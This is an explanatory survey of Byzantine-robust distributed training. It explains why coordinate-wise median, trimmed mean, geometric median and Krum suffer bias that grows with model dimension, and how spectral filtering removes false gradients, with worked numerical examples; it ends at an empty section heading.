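# Spectral filtering for Byzantine-robust training and its quadratic cost in the number of parameters

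## What is Byzantine-robust training?

Byzantine-robust training is a way to train one machine-learning model on many computers when some of them may send false results. In ordinary distributed training, a central server collects a proposed correction to the model from every machine, averages the corrections and applies the average. Byzantine-robust training replaces the average with a function of the corrections whose output a minority of false ones cannot change much. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who besiege a city and must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. Computer scientists have since called a fault Byzantine when they assume nothing about the form it takes.

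False results can come from faulty hardware as well as from attackers. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues note in *Agora* (2026) that Meta's training of the language model Llama 3 405B was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of faulty processors or memory. The engineers noticed those faults because they stopped the run, but a fault that only corrupts some of the numbers a machine sends is harder to catch. Attackers become a concern once strangers can take part in training, as they now do. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues describe in *Covenant-72B* (2026) a 72-billion-parameter language model whose training anyone with suitable hardware could join over the internet.

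### One training round

The d parameters of a model (the numbers that training adjusts) form a point θ in d-dimensional space. The loss measures how badly the model does on its training examples, and the gradient is a list of d numbers, each giving how fast the loss changes with one parameter. A small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small random sample of examples, takes a small step against that estimate, and repeats.

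Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, set out the distributed version that most later work follows. The server sends the current θ to all n machines. Each machine draws its own sample, computes a gradient vector and returns it. The server turns the n vectors g₁, …, gₙ into one vector by means of a function F, and updates the parameters:

θ_new = θ − γ · F(g₁, …, gₙ)

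where γ is the step size. If a machine sends nothing, the server treats its vector as zero. The honest vectors differ from one another because each machine saw different examples, but each equals the true gradient on average. Some systems save bandwidth by letting every machine take many steps alone and then send the total change in its parameters (30 steps in the Covenant run). The server's problem stays the same, since it still has n vectors of length d and needs one.

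The function F is the **aggregation rule**. It is usually the plain average, which was the only rule Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues found in the deployed systems they examined in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021).

A single dishonest machine can set the plain average to any value. Suppose three honest machines training a model with one parameter send 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, whose average is 1. If a fourth machine sends −23, the average becomes −5, and the model takes a step five times too large in the wrong direction. To produce any other average U, the fourth machine sends 4U − 3. With d parameters, it does the same in each coordinate separately. Blanchard and colleagues prove more generally that if the rule is a weighted sum with fixed non-zero weights, one machine that knows the other vectors can make the output equal any vector. Giving that machine a weight of zero would prevent this,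 but the server would have to know which machine it is.

Limiting the size of each vector helps only in part. Lidin and colleagues rescaled every submission relative to the median length so that no participant could dominate by sending a very large vector. But in the example, a false value of −1 is no larger in magnitude than an honest one, and it still lowers the average from 1 to 0.5.

### The threat model

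A **Byzantine machine** is one that may send anything, through malice or malfunction, possibly in coordination with others. The **bias** of an aggregation rule is the distance between its output and the average of the vectors the honest machines sent in that round. That average itself differs a little from the true gradient. In the example, the false value of −23 gives the plain average a bias of 6.

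The usual threat model has an honest server and a strong adversary that controls a fraction ε of the n machines. These Byzantine machines know the aggregation rule, see the honest vectors before they choose their own, and can coordinate. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) hides from the adversary only the random numbers that the server draws during aggregation.

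Two machines that coordinate can defeat a rule that works against one. Suppose the server tries to find a typical vector by picking the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. This works against a single false vector. But suppose five machines send 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 97 and 25, where the last two are false. The average of all five is 25, and the average always minimises the sum of squared distances, so the server picks 25. The 97 pulls the average away from the true values, and the other false value is chosen to match the shifted average. Blanchard and colleagues give this construction in general form as a reason for ignoring distant vectors.

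No rule works when ε is one half or more. If two machines send 1 and two send 9, the server cannot tell which pair is honest, and any output that is right if one pair is honest is wrong if the other is. Proofs for particular rules often require a smaller ε. Lee and colleagues assume ε is below 1/12 in theirs, though their rule still worked at 0.20 in experiments.

Papers differ on whether the set of Byzantine machines can change between rounds. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) allows a different set in each iteration, up to a given size. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, fix the set for the whole run. They prove that if the set can change every round, past behaviour carries no information about any machine, and some error remains however long training lasts.

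Researchers disagree about how large ε gets in practice. Shejwalkar and colleagues object that many papers assume 25% or more. For Gboard, Google's phone keyboard with about a billion installations, 25% would mean an attacker controlling about 250 million phones. The objection is good for phones but weak for open training runs with few participants. The Covenant run combined an average of 16.9 vectors per round, so one dishonest participant whose vector was included would have made up about 6% of the total.

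### False vectors and poisoned examples

In federated training, as in the phone keyboard example, participants keep their data and send only vectors, so a dishonest participant can send any d numbers. In central training, one organisation gathers the data and computes every gradient itself. An attacker can then only plant bad examples in the data, usually before training starts, which is called data poisoning. The resulting vectors are still genuine gradients of the loss on those examples.

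Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the effects of poisoned data and false vectors in simulated federated training with plain averaging. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, poisoned data on 0.1% of the participants cut accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%, while false vectors from only 0.01% cut it to 73.4%. They count such results as evidence that plain averaging is robust at realistic values of ε, which seems generous given the ten-point loss from false vectors.

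The two attacks also differ in theory. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) studies how much the trained model's loss on any example can change when one honest training example is replaced. This quantity limits how much worse the model does on new data than on its training data. For one strong aggregation rule, and ε between one third and one half, Byzantine machines can increase it by an amount that grows like √(ε/(1 − 2ε)), which has no upper limit as ε nears one half. Poisoned data adds only about ε/(1 − ε), which stays below 1. The difference arises because a Byzantine machine can see the honest machines' vectors and change its message when they change, while poisoned data is fixed in advance.

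Poisoning is still a serious threat. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) prove that an attacker can turn any attack that sends false vectors into one that uses false data, provided the federated system fits a separate model to each participant and provably learns when given enough honest data.

A guarantee against arbitrary vectors also covers poisoned examples, provided that ε is the fraction of vectors affected, which can be much larger than the fraction of examples. If 1% of the examples are bad and each vector averages the gradients of 100 randomly chosen ones, about 63% of the vectors include at least one bad example, so no rule can rely on an honest majority. A central trainer using these methods therefore has to apply them to the gradients of single examples or very small groups.

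### Variance in many directions

A false vector can go undetected among the honest ones if the honest ones are widely scattered, so every bound on the bias depends on their scatter. In one dimension, the variance measures this scatter as the average squared distance from the mean. In more dimensions, the variance depends on the direction in which it is measured.

Suppose four honest machines train a model with two parameters and send the vectors (5, 4), (1, 0), (4, 1) and (2, 3). Their mean is (3, 2), and each coordinate has variance 2.5. The variance along any other direction is the variance of the vectors' positions when projected onto a line in that direction. It is 4 along the rising diagonal, (1, 1), and 1 along the falling diagonal, (1, −1). The vectors are therefore more spread out along one diagonal than the other, which can't be seen from the coordinate variances alone.

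The **covariance matrix** Σ is a d-by-d table. The entry in row j and column k is the product of a vector's deviations from the mean in coordinates j and k, averaged over the vectors. In the example, both diagonal entries are 2.5 and both off-diagonal entries are 1.5. The variance along a direction u of length 1 is uᵀΣu. The **top eigenvalue** is the largest variance along any direction, 4 in the example, and the **top eigenvector** is the direction that attains it, the rising diagonal. The **total variance** is the sum of the variances over all coordinates, here 2.5 + 2.5 = 5. It also equals the average squared distance of the vectors from their mean.

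The top eigenvalue and the total variance are close in the two-dimensional example, at 4 and 5, but they can differ greatly in many dimensions. If the variance is σ² in every direction, the top eigenvalue is σ² and the total variance is dσ². For a billion parameters and σ = 1, honest vectors then lie about 31,600 from their mean, although they typically stray by only about 1 along any single direction. The ratio of total variance to top eigenvalue can reach d for the distribution from which the honest machines draw, or for a matrix computed from more vectors than parameters. For a matrix computed from n vectors, the ratio is at most n − 1, because n points vary around their mean in at most n − 1 independent directions.

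Papers on robustness use both quantities as yardsticks, and it is easy to miss which one a theorem relies on. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, rate a rule by the worst possible ratio of squared bias to total variance. Lee and colleagues, like Boudou and colleagues, use the top eigenvalue and ask for

bias ≤ β · √(top eigenvalue of the honest vectors).

The bound is **dimension-free** when β does not depend on d. For simple rules such as the median of each coordinate, β can grow like √d. Spectral filtering keeps β constant by repeatedly finding the top eigenvector and removing or down-weighting the vectors that lie far out along it.

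Some bias is unavoidable by either measure. Suppose nine machines out of ten send 0 and one sends 1. If the nine are the honest ones, their vectors are identical, so a good rule must return 0. But the Byzantine machine might be one of the nine. The honest vectors are then eight zeros and a one, with mean 1/9 and variance 8/81. The rule still returns 0, so its squared bias is 1/81, an eighth of the variance. For any ε, the same argument gives a ratio of ε/(1 − 2ε), which Bareilles and colleagues state as a lower limit for every rule.

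### Growth rates and sizes

Papers state how running times and error bounds grow, leaving out constant factors. A running time is O(nd) if, for large n and d, it is at most some constant times nd. It is Ω(nd) if it is at least some positive constant times nd, and Θ(nd) if it is both O(nd) and Ω(nd). A tilde, as in Õ(nd), means that the bound also leaves out logarithmic factors. These are small next to d but not always negligible. For example, the base-2 logarithm of a billion is about 30. An Ω bound for one algorithm does not rule out a faster algorithm for the same task.

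The number of vectors n is often between ten and a few thousand. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) aimed for 6,500 phones per round in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, for models of 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters. The Covenant run, by contrast, combined at most 20 vectors, each describing a change to 72 billion parameters. The smallest networks in the literature on robust training have about 10⁵ parameters. The largest open models have more than 10¹², such as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* with 2.8 trillion.

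In large language models, the number of parameters, d, exceeds the number of vectors, n, by a factor of a billion or more. Lee and colleagues give the running time of earlier filtering methods as Ω(nd²) and that of their own as Õ(nd). With 20 vectors and a billion parameters, nd is 2 × 10¹⁰ and nd² is 2 × 10¹⁹. One modern processor can do the first number of operations in well under a second.

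## Why do simple robust averages get worse as models grow?

The simplest replacements for the plain average use the same idea as the median, which is that a minority of extreme values cannot move the middle of a list very far. These methods are fast and work well for a single number, but for a vector of d numbers, the small errors in each coordinate add up to a bias that grows with √d.

### Four simple rules

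The **coordinate-wise median** returns the middle of the n received values for each coordinate. The **trimmed mean** drops the εn largest and εn smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. Both rules sort or partly sort n numbers d times, which takes Õ(nd) time.

The **geometric median** treats each vector as a whole. It is the point v that minimizes the sum of distances ‖v − g₁‖ + … + ‖v − gₙ‖ to the received vectors. No exact formula exists for it, so the server approximates it in repeated passes over the vectors. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) puts the total running time at Õ(nd), though *SpectralKrum* (2025) counts the repeated passes as a drawback for large networks.

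**Krum**, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, returns one of the received vectors unchanged. For each vector, it adds up the squared distances to the nearest n − εn − 2 others, then picks the vector with the smallest total. Ignoring the farthest vectors defeats an attack in which one false vector pulls the average towards another. The server compares every pair, which takes O(n²(d + log n)) time. With 1,000 machines, that is roughly 1,000 times as much computation as a plain average, but it still grows only linearly with d.

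### A small error in every coordinate

Suppose 1,000 machines train a model with a million parameters, and 100 of the machines are Byzantine, so the Byzantine fraction ε is 0.1. The honest values in every coordinate are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The Byzantine machines send positive values in every coordinate.

Take one coordinate first. The median m has half of all the received values below it. The false values all lie above m, so those below it are all honest, and honest values make up nine tenths of the total. Therefore

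0.9 · Φ(m) = 0.5,

where Φ(m) is the share of the standard normal distribution below m. This gives Φ(m) = 0.556 and m ≈ 0.14. The false values could be 0.2 or a billion, and the median would still move by 0.14.

An error of 0.14 standard deviations in one number is small. But the same thing happens in all d coordinates, and the length of the vector (0.14, 0.14, …, 0.14) is

√(d · 0.14²) = 0.14 · √d.

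The median's bias is 140 for a million parameters and about 4,400 for a billion. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) gives the general form for normal data, where the median's error is at most a constant times ε in one dimension but can grow to order ε√d in d dimensions.

The other rules do no better. The table gives each rule's approximate bias for two false vectors, one with an enormous value in every coordinate and one with 1 in every coordinate.

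| Rule | Bias, enormous false values | Bias, false values of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | no limit | 100 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 140 | 140 |
| Trimmed mean | 213 | 125 |
| Geometric median | 112 | 112 |
| Krum | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When the false values are enormous, the trimmed mean removes all of them, but it also removes the 100 lowest honest values in each coordinate, so the average of what remains is 0.213. When the false values are 1, they stay in the average because the top tenth consists of honest values above 1.22.

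The geometric median fails even though it does not treat coordinates separately. At the minimising point, the unit vectors pointing from it to the received vectors must sum to zero. The false vectors all contribute in the same direction. An honest vector is about √d away, nearly at right angles to that direction, so it contributes little in the opposite direction. If the false vectors move the output a distance t, the two sides balance when 0.9 · t/√(d + t²) = 0.1, which gives t = √(d/80), or about 0.11√d. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) pointed out this growth with dimension, and *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) restates it as an error of order ε√d for standard normal data.

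Krum has the largest bias because it returns a single vector, and a single honest vector lies about √d from the average. If the false values are enormous, Krum picks an honest vector, and the bias is that vector's noise. If the 100 false vectors are identical and have 1 in every coordinate, each has 99 neighbours at distance zero, so Krum picks one of them. The bias is again 1,000, but in a direction the attacker chose.

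When the false values are 1, the plain average beats every robust rule in the table. The robust rules limit the damage from enormous values, but that limit grows with the model's size.

### What a bound without the dimension would give

The honest distribution in the example has variance 1 in every direction, so the top eigenvalue of its covariance matrix is 1. Diakonikolas and Kane report that efficient algorithms can keep the error to a constant times σ√ε, where σ² is an upper limit on that eigenvalue, and that no rule can do better in general. Here σ is 1 and √ε is 0.32, so even with a constant of 10, the error would be at most 3.2, compared with 140 for the median. The limit would still be 3.2 with a billion parameters.

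This comparison assumes far more machines than parameters, which is never the case for large models. The vectors from 900 honest machines vary in at most 899 directions, so if their total variance is about a million, their top eigenvalue is at least about 1,100. A dimension-free bound on the bias is then at least a constant times √(0.1 × 1,100), which is about 10. With 18 honest machines out of 20, it is at least a constant times 75, while the median's bias is still 140 or more. Most of the advantage over the median is therefore lost when there are few machines, however many parameters the model has.

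### The lower bound

The median works fairly well on normal data, because their mean and median coincide. Suppose instead that nine tenths of the honest values in each coordinate are 0 and one tenth are 10/3, independently across coordinates, and that the Byzantine machines simply send zeros. The honest values have mean 1/3 and variance 1, but the median returns 0, and the trimmed mean, which drops the highest tenth, returns 0 or nearly 0. The bias is then about 1/3 in each coordinate, or about 333 in Euclidean norm for a vector of a million coordinates.

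In a single coordinate, every rule has a worst-case error of at least about σ√ε. Rules that work coordinate by coordinate can have this error in all d coordinates, which gives a total error of length σ√(εd). *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a lower bound on the worst-case error of the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median when the only assumption is that the top eigenvalue is at most σ². For the geometric median, the construction on normal data described above gives a smaller error, ε√d, which also grows in proportion to √d.

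Skewed data can bias these rules even when every machine is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues give a distribution with mean 1.5, variance 0.75 and median 1.26. Collecting more samples doesn't remove the gap of 0.24 between the mean and the median. Over a million independent coordinates, it adds up to a bias of 240 in Euclidean distance.

### Where the factor goes in papers that bound total variance

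Many papers nevertheless state guarantees for these four rules that contain no d. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) rate rules by κ, the worst ratio of squared bias to total variance, as Bareilles and colleagues do. They prove that κ is bounded for all four rules by a quantity that depends only on ε, and describe this as eliminating the dependence on dimension for the median and the trimmed mean.

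The theorem is correct, but it allows a bias that grows like √d. The total variance in the example is d, so the theorem allows a bias of up to √κ · √d. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, give κ = 4(1 + ε/(1 − 2ε))² for the geometric median, which is about 5 when ε is 0.1. The bound is then 2,250 for a million parameters and 71,000 for a billion. They acknowledge that this definition "suffers from an obfuscation of the dependency on the dimension" and give a second one that replaces the total variance with the top eigenvalue.

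Writing σ² for the total variance also hides the dimension. Zhu and colleagues examine an earlier analysis of the median and trimmed mean, in which the error is proportional to a constant σ̃ and σ̃² bounds the total variance. For standard normal noise, σ̃ equals √d. Karimireddy and colleagues also use σ² for a bound on the total variance. Blanchard and colleagues instead write the total variance as dσ², which shows the dimension explicitly. Their guarantee for Krum requires the true gradient to be longer than η√d · σ, where η depends on n and ε. For 1,000 machines, 100 of them Byzantine, η is about 157, so with a million parameters and σ = 1 the gradient would have to be longer than about 157,000.

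These different ways of measuring error explain some contradictions in the literature. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) attributes "dimension-independent robustness" to the geometric median and a factor of √d to the coordinate-wise median, while Lai and colleagues prove that the geometric median's error grows with the dimension. The 2026 paper measures bias relative to the overall scatter of the vectors, which itself grows with d, whereas Lai and colleagues measure it relative to the variance in a single direction.

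A bound in terms of the top eigenvalue is stronger than one in terms of the total variance, since the top eigenvalue never exceeds the total variance, but it is harder to achieve. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023) achieves it by checking every subset of (1 − ε)n vectors and averaging the subset whose covariance has the smallest top eigenvalue. For 1,000 machines and ε = 0.1, the number of subsets has 140 digits.

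### Why discarding long vectors does not help

Discarding vectors of unusual length before averaging works in two or three dimensions, because most honest vectors lie near their mean and a harmful one has to lie far from it. But in a million dimensions, nearly every honest vector in the example has a length within a few units of 1,000, and any two of them are about √(2d), or 1,414, apart.

A false vector with 1 in every coordinate has length exactly 1,000. Its distance from a typical honest vector is also about 1,414. A server that discards everything noticeably longer than 1,000 keeps all 100 false vectors, and the average of what it keeps is off by 100. Diakonikolas and Kane describe the general form of this attack, in which false vectors at distance √d, all in one direction, shift the average by ε√d. A length limit is still a useful first step because it stops a few vectors from doing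 unlimited damage, and Lai and colleagues begin their algorithm with one.

Discarding short vectors as well would not protect the median. False vectors with 0.2 in every coordinate have length 200 and are closer to the true mean than any honest vector, but they still move the median by the full 0.14 per coordinate. If the server rejects them, the attacker can return to vectors of length 1,000.

The false vectors do stand out along the diagonal direction, in which all coordinates rise equally. The honest vectors have variance 1 in this direction and almost all lie between −4 and 4, while the false vectors with 1 in every coordinate lie at 1,000. A server that knew this direction could remove them at once, but the attacker can choose any direction, and the server cannot identify it from single coordinates or from the vectors' lengths.

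### Does the worst case occur?

These are worst cases, but an attacker needs little knowledge to carry out the attack in the example. Each false value only has to lie on the chosen side of the median, within the ordinary spread of the honest values. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) builds a practical attack on this principle. The Byzantine machines estimate the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate from their own honest gradients, then shift every coordinate slightly. The attack succeeded against the trimmed mean and Krum. Against Krum, a few machines are enough to make the estimate, and only one of them has to send the false vector.

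The direction of the bias matters as well as its size. If the true value of a coordinate is 0.1 and the noise has standard deviation 1, a shift of −0.14 reverses the sign, and training moves that parameter the wrong way. *Fall of Empires* (2019) uses this weakness to make the output of the median or Krum point against the true gradient. Karimireddy and colleagues show that perturbations too small to detect in one round can accumulate over many. In their experiments on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, every rule that used only the current round's vectors lost considerable accuracy under the 2019 attack.

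It is less certain that a better bound on the bias leads to a better model. Karimireddy and colleagues doubted this in 2021. Zhu and colleagues later compared rules with dimension-free bounds with six other methods, under five attacks on two datasets, and found that these rules performed best or close to best in every case. The results are encouraging, but two datasets are weak evidence about models with billions of parameters.

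Another objection is that the examples above assume that honest gradients vary equally in all directions, which makes the total variance d times the top eigenvalue. If real gradients vary mostly in a few directions, the two quantities are much closer, and so are the guarantees based on them. Suppose nearly all the variance lies equally along 100 directions. The total variance is then 100 times the top eigenvalue, and a guarantee based on it is weaker by a factor of 10, compared with 1,000 in the earlier example. Gaucher and colleagues likewise note that using the top eigenvalue helps most when the variance is nearly equal in all directions. Theory cannot determine which case applies to a given network, so its gradients have to be measured. Even a ratio of 10,000, far smaller than a billion parameters, would weaken the guarantee by a factor of 100.

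## How does spectral filtering find false gradients?

Spectral filtering looks for a direction in which the received vectors vary more than honest vectors should. False vectors can move the average a long way only if many of them lie far out on the same side, which raises the variance in that direction. The server can therefore find the direction by computing the top eigenvector of their covariance matrix, without knowing beforehand which direction the attacker chose.

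The method relies on measured variances, which are accurate in every direction only when n is much larger than d. We assume for now that a million machines train a model with 10,000 parameters, and that a tenth of the machines are Byzantine, so ε is 0.1. We also assume that the honest vectors are normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction.

### False vectors that move the average add variance

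Write μ_H for the mean of the honest vectors and μ_F for the mean of the false ones. The average of all n vectors is (1 − ε)μ_H + εμ_F, so its distance from the honest mean is

δ = ε · ‖μ_F − μ_H‖.

This δ is the bias of the plain average. To produce it, the attacker has to place the mean of the false vectors at a distance of δ/ε from the honest mean. When ε is 0.1, that distance is ten times the bias.

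Now measure the variance along the line through the two means. Part of it comes from the scatter within each group, and the rest comes from the distance between the groups. The honest mean lies δ from the overall average, and the false mean lies (1 − ε)δ/ε from it on the other side. Weighting the squared distances by the sizes of the groups gives

(1 − ε) · δ² + ε · ((1 − ε)δ/ε)² = (1 − ε)δ²/ε.

A shift of δ therefore adds (1 − ε)δ²/ε to the variance in the direction of the shift, on top of the scatter within the groups.

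Suppose each false vector consists of ordinary noise plus 10 units along one direction. The average moves by 1, and the variance in that direction rises by 0.9 · 1/0.1 = 9, from 1 to 10. As in the earlier example, the lengths are not unusual, since an honest vector's length is about 100, give or take 0.7, and a false one's is about 100.5.

The same equation gives the server a guarantee. The scatter within the groups is never negative, so the added variance cannot exceed the top eigenvalue λ of all the received vectors. Rearranging gives

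δ ≤ √(ελ/(1 − ε)).

The server can compute the top eigenvalue λ without knowing which vectors are false. In the example, λ is 10, so the bias is at most 1.05, and the actual bias is 1. If λ were 1.1, the bias could be at most 0.35, whatever the false vectors looked like. A small λ therefore guarantees that the average has little bias. But λ can also be large because the honest vectors vary a lot, so a large value does not prove that any vectors are false.

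The server also does not have to find every false vector. If the 100,000 false vectors had length 100 but pointed in random directions, they would mostly cancel, and the average would move by only about 0.03. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that such vectors may be impossible to tell from honest ones, but that this does not matter because only false vectors that pull in the same direction do harm.

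### From the Tukey median to the first fast methods

Statisticians knew long before 2016 that a good rule has to check the data in every direction. The Tukey median, which generalises the ordinary median to many dimensions, is based on the median of the vectors' projections onto each line. For normal data its error is a constant times ε, with no factor of d. But there are infinitely many lines, and computing the Tukey median exactly is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm does it in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Faster approximations exist, but they get worse as the dimension grows. In 1997 Peter Huber, one of the founders of robust statistics, complained that hardly any of the recently proposed methods could handle a table of 2,000 rows and 50 columns.

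Removing outliers along the top eigenvector came from work on learning linear classifiers from maliciously corrupted examples. Klivans and colleagues used it for that problem in 2009, but their error still grew with the logarithm of the dimension. Diakonikolas and Kane attribute this growth to the method removing only outliers. A better method has to allow for losing some honest vectors too.

In 2016 two groups independently found polynomial-time methods for estimating a mean. Lai and colleagues first discard extremely long vectors, which limits the total variance. At least half of the eigenvalues must then be close to normal, so the plain average is accurate in the corresponding directions, and the algorithm repeats the procedure on the remaining half of the space. The repeated halving leaves a factor of √(log d) in the error. Diakonikolas, Kamath, Kane, Li, Moitra and Stewart achieved an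 error that does not depend on the dimension. They gave two algorithms, one based on convex optimisation and one that became known as the filter. The filter was easier to run because it requires computing little more than eigenvectors.

### The algorithm

The version that gradually reduces weights is the simplest to analyse. Every vector gᵢ has a weight cᵢ between 0 and 1.

1. Set every weight to 1.
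2. Compute the weighted mean μ of the vectors.
3. Find the top eigenvalue λ and the top eigenvector v of the weighted covariance matrix.
4. If λ is below a threshold, return μ and stop.
5. Give each vector the score τᵢ = (v · (gᵢ − μ))², its squared distance from the mean along v.
6. Multiply each weight cᵢ by 1 − τᵢ/τ_max, where τ_max is the largest score among the vectors that still have weight. Go back to step 2.

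The vector with the largest score loses all its weight, and a vector with half that score loses half. An approximate eigenvector is enough for step 3. *Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization* (Hopkins, Li and Zhang, 2020) requires only a direction whose variance is at least seven eighths of the maximum.

In the example, v is the direction the attacker chose, and the average lies 1 unit along it. The honest vectors have a mean score of 2, of which 1 comes from their own scatter and 1 from the shift in the average. The false vectors lie about 9 units from the average and have a mean score of 82. The honest vectors contribute 0.9 · 2 = 1.8 to the variance of 10, and the false ones contribute 0.1 · 82 = 8.2. Only 10% of the vectors are false, but they account for 82% of the total score and therefore 82% of the weight removed in this pass.

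The largest score among a million vectors is about 180. The first pass therefore removes about 46% of the false weight and 1% of the honest weight, and the bias falls from 1 to about 0.57. Later passes lower it further.

### Why false vectors lose more weight

The first pass works well here because the false vectors are far from the honest ones. An attacker who knows the rule would place them closer, but they would then do less harm. The following argument covers every possible placement.

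Let σ² be the top eigenvalue of the honest vectors, and let W_H and W_F be the honest and false weight that remain. Adding up all the scores, each multiplied by its vector's weight, gives (W_H + W_F)λ. The honest vectors' part of this sum has two sources:

- Their scatter around their own mean contributes at most (1 − ε)nσ².
- The distance between their mean and the overall mean also contributes. By the variance equation, the square of this distance along v is at most λW_F/W_H. Multiplied by the honest weight, that comes to at most λW_F.

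The honest vectors hold less than half of the total score if (1 − ε)nσ² + λW_F is less than (W_H + W_F)λ/2, or equivalently if

(W_H − W_F) · λ > 2(1 − ε)nσ².

At the start, W_H − W_F is (1 − 2ε)n. As long as every pass removes at least as much false weight as honest weight, this difference does not shrink. So whenever

λ > 2(1 − ε)σ²/(1 − 2ε),

the next pass removes more false weight than honest weight. For ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is 2.25σ².

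If the server uses this value as its threshold, the filter removes at most εn of honest weight, because there is only εn of false weight to remove. It eventually stops because every pass removes at least one vector completely. When it stops, the remaining false vectors can shift the mean by at most 0.5σ, and the missing honest weight can shift it by at most another 0.35σ. The bias is therefore below 0.86σ in any number of dimensions. In the same setting, with σ = 1 and 10,000 parameters, the coordinate-wise median can have a bias of 14.

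The filter has to stop before it starts removing more honest weight than false weight. If the false vectors lie only 3 units out, they move the average by 0.3 and raise the variance to 1.81. Another pass would then remove too much honest weight, because the honest vectors are nine times as numerous and account for 54% of the score. The filter stops before that pass because the variance is below the threshold of 2.25, and the remaining bias of 0.3 is well within the guarantee.

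### Stability of the honest vectors

Any filter that removes false vectors also removes some honest ones, and nobody knows in advance which. A guarantee therefore needs the honest vectors to keep roughly the same mean and variance whichever small part of them is missing. Diakonikolas and Kane call this property stability. With the units chosen so that the honest variance is 1, a set of honest vectors is **stable** with radius r if the following two conditions hold for every direction and for every subset that contains at least a fraction 1 − ε of the set:

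- The mean of the subset lies within r of the true mean along that direction.
- The average squared distance of the subset from the true mean along that direction is within r²/ε of 1.

The honest vectors in the example satisfy both conditions with r of about 0.2. Deleting the top tenth along a line shifts their mean the most, by 0.195. Deleting the outermost twentieth on each side reduces their variance the most, from 1 to 0.62. This drop of 0.38 matches r²/ε with r = 0.195.

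The smallest possible r depends on the tails of the distribution. For normal data, r is of order ε√(log(1/ε)) if n is at least of order d/ε². If the server knows only that the top eigenvalue is at most 1, r is of order √ε, because a few honest vectors can lie far out and contribute much of the mean. The ratio between these two values grows as ε shrinks. Deleting 1% of a normal distribution moves its mean by at most 0.027, while deleting 1% of an arbitrary distribution with variance 1 can move it by 0.10.

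Stability also gives a tighter bound on the bias. The bound √(ελ/(1 − ε)) can be loose because most of λ may be ordinary honest variance. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that if the honest set is stable and the covariance of all received vectors has top eigenvalue 1 + x, the bias is at most a constant times (r + √(εx)). As x approaches 0, this bound approaches a constant times r. The proof requires that the honest variance not fall far below 1, because false vectors could then make up the difference without raising the top eigenvalue. The filter also requires that the honest variance not rise far above 1, because honest vectors would then get high scores.

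*Resilience* (Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant, 2017) showed that the condition on the mean is enough if computing time does not matter. A set is resilient if every large subset has nearly the same mean as the whole. The server could search for any resilient set of (1 − ε)n vectors and return its mean. That set and the honest set share at least (1 − 2ε)n vectors, and each set's mean is close to the mean of the shared vectors, so the two means are close. But this search takes exponential time, like the search over subsets described earlier. The condition on the variance makes a fast algorithm possible because an eigenvalue is easy to compute.

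### Removing vectors instead of reducing weights

The original filter removed vectors outright. It assumed that honest data was normally distributed with known variance, and looked for a distance beyond which there were far more vectors than a normal distribution would produce. In the example, a million normally distributed values would almost never include one more than 6 units from the average, yet about 99,900 of the received vectors lie that far out, so the server can discard them all at once. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that, for normally distributed data, such a distance always exists while the variance is too high, and that at least two thirds of the vectors removed are false.

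For this kind of cut, the server needs to know how the tails of the honest distribution fall off. If it knows only a limit on the variance, an attacker may be able to place false vectors where every fixed cut removes too many honest ones. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) solved this in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* by choosing the cut at random. In the simplest form, the server draws a number between 0 and the largest score, τ_max, and removes every vector whose score is at or above it. A vector with score τᵢ is then removed with probability τᵢ/τ_max, which equals the share of its weight that it would have lost in the other version. On average, the filter therefore removes more false vectors than honest ones.

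One unlucky draw can still remove many honest vectors. To bound this risk, Diakonikolas and Kane count the honest vectors that are missing plus the false ones that remain. This count does not grow on average and cannot fall below zero, so the chance that it ever triples is at most one third. They also note that randomness can help, because with a fixed average, a chance of unusually bad results has to come with a chance of results better than the guarantee.

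In practice, random removal is usually faster. In the example, a cut at a score of 45 would remove 99% of the false vectors and almost certainly no honest ones. Reducing the weights gradually is safer, because the argument about honest and false weight is then certain to hold, but it may eliminate only one vector per pass, which can mean a very large number of passes with 100,000 false vectors. On real data with planted outliers, random filters typically needed only a few passes.

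Diakonikolas and Kane also describe a filter that works for any stable set, regardless of its tails. It keeps the εn highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Only the most extreme honest vectors then add to the total score, and stability keeps their contribution small. When the false vectors lie 3 units out, this change raises their share of the total from 46% to about 78%. The server could then keep filtering where the simpler rule has to stop, but it would have to know that the honest variance is 1 rather than 1.81.

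### The saddle-point procedure

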